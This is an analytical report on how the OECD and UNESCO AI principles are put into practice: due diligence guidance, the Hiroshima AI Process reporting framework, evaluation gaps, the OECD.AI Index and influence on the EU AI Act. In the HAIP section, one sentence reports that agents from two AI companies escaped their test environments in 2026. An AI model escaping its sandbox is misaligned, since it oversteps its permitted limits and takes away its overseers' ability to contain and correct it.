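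The guidance can also be used in a complaints process, an advantage that EIA and ALTAI lack. People who believe that a company has broken the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises can complain to a National Contact Point, a government office that offers mediation but cannot impose penalties. OECD Watch recommends citing the new guidance in such complaints. Australia's contact point, AusNCP, calls the guidance the most comprehensive available on AI risk management in its *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, though promoting OECD standards is part of the office's job. AusNCP also reported that the OECD planned an online tool for mid-2026 to help companies compare the guidance with national rules.

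### A tool that screens welfare claims

Suppose a welfare office wants to buy a tool that selects claims for fraud checks. The table lists some of the questions that would matter most.

| Procedure | Who answers | Questions | Resulting document |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RAM** | National team | Does the government tell people when AI profiles them for a public service? Is there a special approval process for buying AI? | Country report and roadmap, with no verdict on the tool |
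| **EIA** | Welfare office, with the supplier | Would a method without AI work? Is the tool less accurate for some groups? Can claimants appeal, and how soon would the office correct a mistake? | Completed assessment, which the office may publish |
| **ALTAI** | Developer or welfare office | Can staff oversee and stop the tool? How has the developer tested it for bias? | Self-assessment for internal use |
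| **OECD due diligence guidance** | Supplier | Could the tool harm claimants? How will the company prevent that, and how will it help to put mistakes right? | No set form; company policies, records and public statements |

If the tool flagged seasonal workers too often because their income rises and falls, RAM would not detect this, although it might reveal that the country has no law under which the workers could seek redress. A careful EIA probably would detect it, because the office should check the tool's accuracy for different groups, including people in different economic circumstances. The team also has to identify who has the least power to influence the tool's development, probably the claimants in this case.

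If the office found the fault only after deployment, the OECD guidance would give the supplier a reason to help remedy the problem. The office is not a company, so it falls outside the guidance's main audience. Even if all four procedures revealed the fault, only a court, a regulator or a minister could force the office to withdraw the tool.

### Developers of advanced AI

In 2023 the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). In March 2024 they committed to monitoring the code's use. According to Brookings, an American think tank, the OECD then developed the HAIP reporting framework, tested it that summer and launched it in February 2025.

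The framework applies the G7's code, not the OECD Recommendation. The code builds on the OECD AI Principles, but submitting a report does not show that a company follows those principles or that its government has done anything to carry out the Recommendation.

According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, the framework covers the code's 11 actions under seven themes:

- risk identification and evaluation
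- risk management and information security
- transparency reporting
- organisational governance and incident management
- content authentication and provenance, meaning ways to show where an image or text came from
- research and investment
- advancing human and global interests

An organisation answers every question, attests that the answers are accurate and repeats the exercise at least once a year. The OECD publishes the answers in full. Its staff check that the organisation is in an eligible country, that no answers are missing and that the links work. They do not check whether the answers are true, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The OECD can remove an organisation from its list of participants for giving false information or acting against its own report, but someone else, such as a journalist or a former employee, would usually have to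 discover the problem first.

The OECD published 25 reports in 2025. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists reports of 10 pages from ABEJA, a Japanese AI company, 18 from Hitachi and 23 from Amazon. UDLAP, a Mexican university, notes in a summary that most of the early reports described risk management in general terms and gave few figures, which made them hard to compare.

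The OECD tried to fix this in version 2.0, launched in late May 2026. Several questions now combine tick boxes with written answers, so readers can count how many organisations claim to follow a practice and see how they describe it. The OECD also simplified the form to attract smaller organisations and added questions about AI agents. It received 31 reports between June and September 2026.

Of these 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (December 2026). Twenty of the 26 reported specific ways of identifying the risks of agents, and 16 described how they manage those risks over the life cycle. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other software that an agent can reach. This wider assessment matters because the same model can do far more damage with access to a company's payment system than in a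 chat window. One of the eight was a very small business, so the approach does not require a large safety department.

These figures count what organisations reported about themselves and do not measure whether the precautions work. Anthropic and OpenAI both submitted reports in April 2025, but agents from both companies escaped their test environments in 2026.

The mix of participants also means that percentages of all respondents reveal little about the few companies that build the most powerful models. The OECD's list for 2026 includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere, but also the Paris transport operator RATP, several consultancies and a Korean school. Nine of the 31 reports came from France, which had none in 2025.

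Of those companies, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral did not report in either year. No Chinese developer did either, though the eligibility rules may exclude them. Amazon, SoftBank and the Israeli developer AI21 reported in 2025 but had not reported again by the end of November 2026, more than a year later. The scheme's rules make this a ground for removal from the list of participants.

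More than 50 organisations had pledged to report under version 2.0, according to the OECD, and 35 reports had appeared by the end of November. More may arrive before 15 January 2027, the deadline for inclusion in the OECD's next analysis.

Companies have their own reasons for taking part. The OECD interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants and found that they were writing for different audiences, including international bodies and policymakers. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Paula Goldman of the software company Salesforce argues that a common framework is needed because countries define risk and transparency differently. Salesforce is not neutral, since it sells AI agents and helped to shape version 2.0. But the argument is plausible, and a published report gives outsiders specific statements to hold a company to.

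UNESCO does not run a comparable public register of reports by developers of advanced AI. Its nearest equivalent is the AI Company Data Initiative, a partnership with the Thomson Reuters Foundation in which companies answer a voluntary questionnaire, based on the UNESCO Recommendation, about how they govern AI. The questionnaire is for companies in all sectors, including those that only use AI, so it focuses less on the risks of the most advanced models. Developers can also complete and publish an EIA, but they don't have to do either.

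## Judging whether the principles have had an effect

The OECD and UNESCO rely mainly on governments' own accounts of how they have applied the principles. Those accounts show fairly well how many policies exist, but they are much weaker evidence that the policies work, or that governments would have acted differently without the two Recommendations.

### What governments have to report

When the OECD Council adopted its Recommendation in 2019, it told its digital policy committee to report on implementation within five years, which led to the review of April 2024. The next report is due by May 2029, within five years of the 2024 revision, and later ones are due at least every ten years. Ten years is a long interval in this field, given that ChatGPT appeared only three and a half years after the 2019 text was adopted.

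The committee has the duty to report, so Adherents are not required to tell the OECD anything. Between reports, the OECD invites officials in about 70 countries and territories twice a year to describe their new policies for its database. The committee also approved interim reports on implementation in 2021 and 2023.

UNESCO's Constitution gives its members a firmer duty to report. UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation*, a working document written before the adoption, gave the usual interval as four years. Counting from the adoption in November 2021, the first round would fall in 2025 and the second in 2029. Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, said that the organisation would ask members to "report regularly on their progress and practices", according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*.

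Anyone using the results of such a consultation should look first at how many members replied. Governments that have done little have the least reason to answer, so a low response rate will probably make progress look better than it is. It also matters whether a government supplied the text of a law or only stated that it had one.

UNESCO also reported that in 2024 it helped 60 member states, nearly a third of its membership, bring the Recommendation's principles into national laws and policies. That figure measures UNESCO's activity, not how many of the 60 passed a law.

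### What the OECD found after five years

In its five-year review, the OECD concluded for one principle after another that the evidence "indicates progress". Only a few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017. By January 2024, 41 Adherents had one and three more were writing one. The database held 1,020 initiatives, of which Adherents and the EU had reported 850.

Much of this progress might have happened anyway. Governments had many reasons to write AI strategies after 2017, including competition with one another. Two of the OECD's examples of transparency, a French law on algorithms in government and the EU's data protection regulation, date from 2016, so they cannot be results of principles the OECD adopted in 2019.

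Other examples did not last. The OECD cited Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act under several principles, but the bill lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued. That same month, President Trump revoked the 2023 American executive order, which the OECD had also cited.

The better evidence comes from governments that named the OECD text as a source. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye reported drawing on it for their national strategies, and Denmark and Ireland for guidelines on AI in the public sector. Mexico consulted it when writing recommendations on personal data. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology used the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems in its framework for managing AI risks. These cases show that officials found the OECD's work useful, but they don't show what officials would have done without it.

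The findings on safety are mixed. Canada requires federal bodies to complete and publish an impact assessment before they launch a system that makes or supports administrative decisions. The Netherlands made a similar assessment of fundamental rights mandatory for public authorities that use algorithms, and Spain set up an agency to supervise AI. These are real obligations and institutions, but the Canadian and Dutch requirements apply to governments' own use of AI. None of the OECD's examples under principle 1.4, the main safety principle, would constrain a company training a powerful general-purpose model.

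Adherents said their main difficulty was turning broad principles into practical measures. Some also lacked technical knowledge or money. The OECD found that initiatives to monitor AI's effects on jobs were limited, and that most measures on human rights and fairness were non-binding. It described the monitoring and evaluation of national AI strategies as "still rare".

### How many programmes governments had evaluated

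In August 2022 an outside researcher counted evaluations of the programmes in the OECD's database. The researcher compared the database's 814 entries, contributed by 61 countries and the EU, with information on national websites. Progress reports did not count as evaluations, because a document had to examine whether a programme had achieved its aims and explain the method used.

Governments claimed to have evaluated 48 of the programmes. The table gives what the researcher found behind those claims.

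| Evidence behind the claim | Programmes |
|---|---|
| **Evaluation with a clear method** | 4 |
| **Evaluation apparently in progress, with no method given** | 3 |
| **No link to an evaluation** | 27 |
| **A report instead of an evaluation** | 8 |
| **A link to an error page** | 3 |
| **A link to a government website without the evaluation** | 2 |
| **A document that the researcher could not translate** | 1 |

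Four out of 814 is 0.49%. Leaving out four duplicate entries and about 30 blank ones hardly changes the result.

The four evaluations covered Canada's national AI strategy, Canadian government funding for the research body Genome Canada, Denmark's innovation fund and Norway's data protection authority. The researcher considered them useful and generally credible, but not completely independent. Only the Canadian strategy is plainly an AI programme, and the Norwegian evaluation dates from 2011. None of the four evaluations tested whether following the OECD AI Principles had made a difference.

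OECD staff replied that most of the initiatives had begun in 2019 or 2020, so it might be too early to evaluate them. They added that they encourage governments to evaluate initiatives and to plan what data they will need. The reply was reasonable for the newer programmes but not for older ones, such as one listed by Italy that began in 1969 and one listed by Belgium that began in 1984. It is also less convincing now that the programmes from 2019 and 2020 are six or seven years old. The OECD's 2024 finding suggests little had changed by then.

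The count covers only what governments had entered in the database, and OECD staff acknowledged that national contacts may not have complete information. A ministry could have published an evaluation without telling the OECD, so the true share was probably higher than 0.49%. Even if it was ten times higher, governments would have evaluated only about 5% of the programmes.

### The OECD.AI Index

Some Adherents had asked the OECD for benchmarks of progress. On 19 February 2026, the OECD published the technical paper for the OECD.AI Index, which combines statistics about a country into scores (OECD, 2026). The Index has five components, one for each of the OECD's recommendations to governments.

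The OECD (2026) builds the scores from 28 indicators in several steps:

1. It adjusts data from different sources so that countries are comparable.
2. It estimates values that are missing.
3. It converts the indicators to a common scale, because a sum of money and a number of policies cannot be added together directly.
4. It decides how much weight each indicator should have.
5. It combines the weighted indicators into scores.

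Each step involves a choice that can move a country up or down. An estimate replaces any figure a government did not report, and different weights could favour a country with strong universities over one with good regulation. The OECD tested how much the results depend on such choices, according to *ОЕСР* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the paper by the National Repository of Academic Texts.

The paper gives results for 2023 and 2024, which differ widely between countries and between components. The OECD reported that Estonia scored close to the OECD average for 2024 and above Latvia and Poland. Its strengths were in its policy environment. An Estonian official would learn more from the component scores than from the overall score, where a good result on one component can hide a poor result on another.

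The Index covers only OECD members, so it leaves out Adherents such as Brazil, Egypt and Singapore. The OECD plans to add other Adherents and members of the Global Partnership on AI when it has comparable data. It does not intend the Index as a ranking or as an absolute measure of implementation. It also advises care when comparing years, because the indicators may change.

The largest gap concerns the values-based principles. While the Index was in development, the OECD wrote on its *AI Index* page that it aimed to cover all aspects of the OECD AI Principles, including whether AI policies and practices are trustworthy. The published version instead focuses on the five recommendations to governments, as the OECD acknowledges. It has no component for human rights, transparency, safety or accountability. Its policy environment component may give a country some credit for regulating AI, but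 that measures government activity. A country could improve its score even if its largest AI company had no way to shut down a misbehaving system, which the override clause is meant to prevent.

The Index also cannot show what caused a good score. A country with excellent research and plenty of investment will do well even if none of its officials has read the Recommendation. The 2023 results could in principle serve as a baseline for judging the May 2024 revision, but only if the OECD keeps enough of the indicators the same.

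Civil society organisations also rate countries. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* uses 12 metrics to assess how well national AI policies fit democratic values. Its first edition rated 30 countries. The next covered 50, drew on more than 100 policy experts and took account of the UNESCO Recommendation. The raters do not work for the governments they rate, so the reports are a useful check on official accounts. However, the centre campaigns on AI policy, and its metrics reflect its own view of good policy.

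### Tracing influence on binding law

Another way to look for influence is to compare a law's text with the principles, but similar wording proves little by itself. A review of 200 sets of AI guidelines found at least 17 recurring principles. When a new law calls for transparency, fairness or accountability, its drafters could have taken the idea from dozens of texts, or from older law on privacy and product safety. The same experts and officials also often work on several texts at once.

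A stronger case needs distinctive wording, a clearly older source, and preferably a statement from the drafters about where they found the wording. The OECD's definition of an AI system comes closest to meeting this standard.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI partly through a list of techniques in an annex. The OECD revised its own definition on 8 November 2023, and EU legislators agreed on the main content of the Act a month later. They had dropped the list, and the Act now uses the OECD's phrases to define an AI system as one that, for "explicit or implicit objectives", "infers, from the input it receives, how to ...". The main difference is that the Act includes autonomy and the ability to adapt in its definition, while the OECD mentions them in a separate sentence. The Act's preamble calls for close alignment with the work of international organisations.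 The Act may also have influenced the OECD's revision, since many EU governments sit on the OECD Council and knew what the Act needed.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, followed the OECD even more closely. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence repeats the OECD's definition almost word for word, including the separate sentence on autonomy. The convention is a treaty that opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the EU, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States signed it that day. A signature alone does not bind a state to carry out a treaty. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and then only for those that have ratified. The Council of Europe's online treaty list shows which states have done so.

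This is a substantial though narrow success for the OECD, because a definition determines which systems a law covers but not how safe they must be.

The HLEG Guidelines had more influence on the content of the AI Act. The Act's preamble names them and lists their seven requirements. Most of these have a counterpart in the rules for high-risk systems, a category that includes many tools for recruiting staff.

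| HLEG requirement | Rules for high-risk systems in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| **Human agency and oversight** | Human oversight |
| **Technical robustness and safety** | Risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| **Privacy and data governance** | Data quality and governance; privacy is mainly a matter for data protection law |
| **Transparency** | Information for the organisations that use the system |
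| **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness** | Checks for bias in data, but no general duty of fairness |
| **Societal and environmental well-being** | No direct counterpart; voluntary codes of conduct can cover it |
| **Accountability** | Technical documentation and record-keeping |

The Commission appointed the expert group and then wrote the proposal for the Act, so the link between the group's advice and the Act is direct. The Act turned some of that general advice into duties that regulators can enforce, but it left environmental well-being largely to voluntary action.

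Dates can rule out an apparent influence. The Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. This resembles the OECD's override clause, but the Commission proposed it in April 2021, three years before the OECD added the clause. The Act's ban on certain kinds of social scoring resembles paragraph 26 of the UNESCO Recommendation, but it was also in the Commission's proposal, seven months before UNESCO's members adopted their text. The HLEG had already recommended a ban on AI-generated citizen scores in 2019.

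### UNESCO's influence on national policy and at the United Nations

National policies offer some evidence of UNESCO's influence, though it is harder to separate from other influences. Chile's government presented a revised AI policy and an AI bill in May 2024, the year after UNESCO published the country's readiness report. The timing suggests that the assessment helped, but the bill sorts AI systems by level of risk, which the EU AI Act does and the UNESCO text does not. The OECD text had also covered Chile since 2019. UNESCO probably contributed to the process, and the drafters probably took at least part of the bill's structure from Europe.

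UNESCO's clearest recent success came on 6 October 2026, when the UN Human Rights Council adopted resolution 63/15 without a vote. It is the council's first detailed resolution devoted only to AI and human rights, and its preamble cites UNESCO's work alongside human rights treaties and earlier UN texts. Thirteen states from four UN regions co-sponsored it. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, who describes the resolution in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*, does not list the OECD Recommendation among its sources.

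Some of the resolution's subjects also suggest that it drew on the UNESCO Recommendation. The preamble mentions cultural diversity and languages with few digital resources, which the Recommendation covers and the OECD text does not. The resolution's references to transparency, accountability and human oversight are too common to be traced to one source. It calls on states to consider human rights when they regulate AI, but it is not binding either, and Shany thinks it falls short in several ways. The citation suggests that UNESCO has standing among diplomats, but it is not yet evidence that any government has changed its conduct.

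### Wide membership and the states that build frontier AI

UNESCO's text applies to about four times as many states as the OECD's, but how much that matters depends on the provision. Most countries buy and use AI systems built elsewhere, so advice on whether a ministry should use AI for a given task is relevant almost everywhere. A provision on the safe development of the most capable models matters mainly in the few countries where companies build them, above all the United States and China.

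Neither text will cover both the United States and China after 31 December 2026, when the United States leaves UNESCO. China was among the members that adopted the UNESCO Recommendation, as Computer Weekly noted, and so accepted its advice against social scoring and mass surveillance. China's adoption would be better evidence of influence if a later Chinese law cited the Recommendation, or if the authorities gave it as a reason for ending a practice.

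In the United States, which the OECD text covers, the standards institute's risk framework is voluntary, and so are the HAIP reports that developers publish. The OECD's work has its strongest legal effect on American developers through the EU AI Act, which binds them when they sell in Europe. The Act uses the OECD's definition of AI, but the EU set the duties it imposes.
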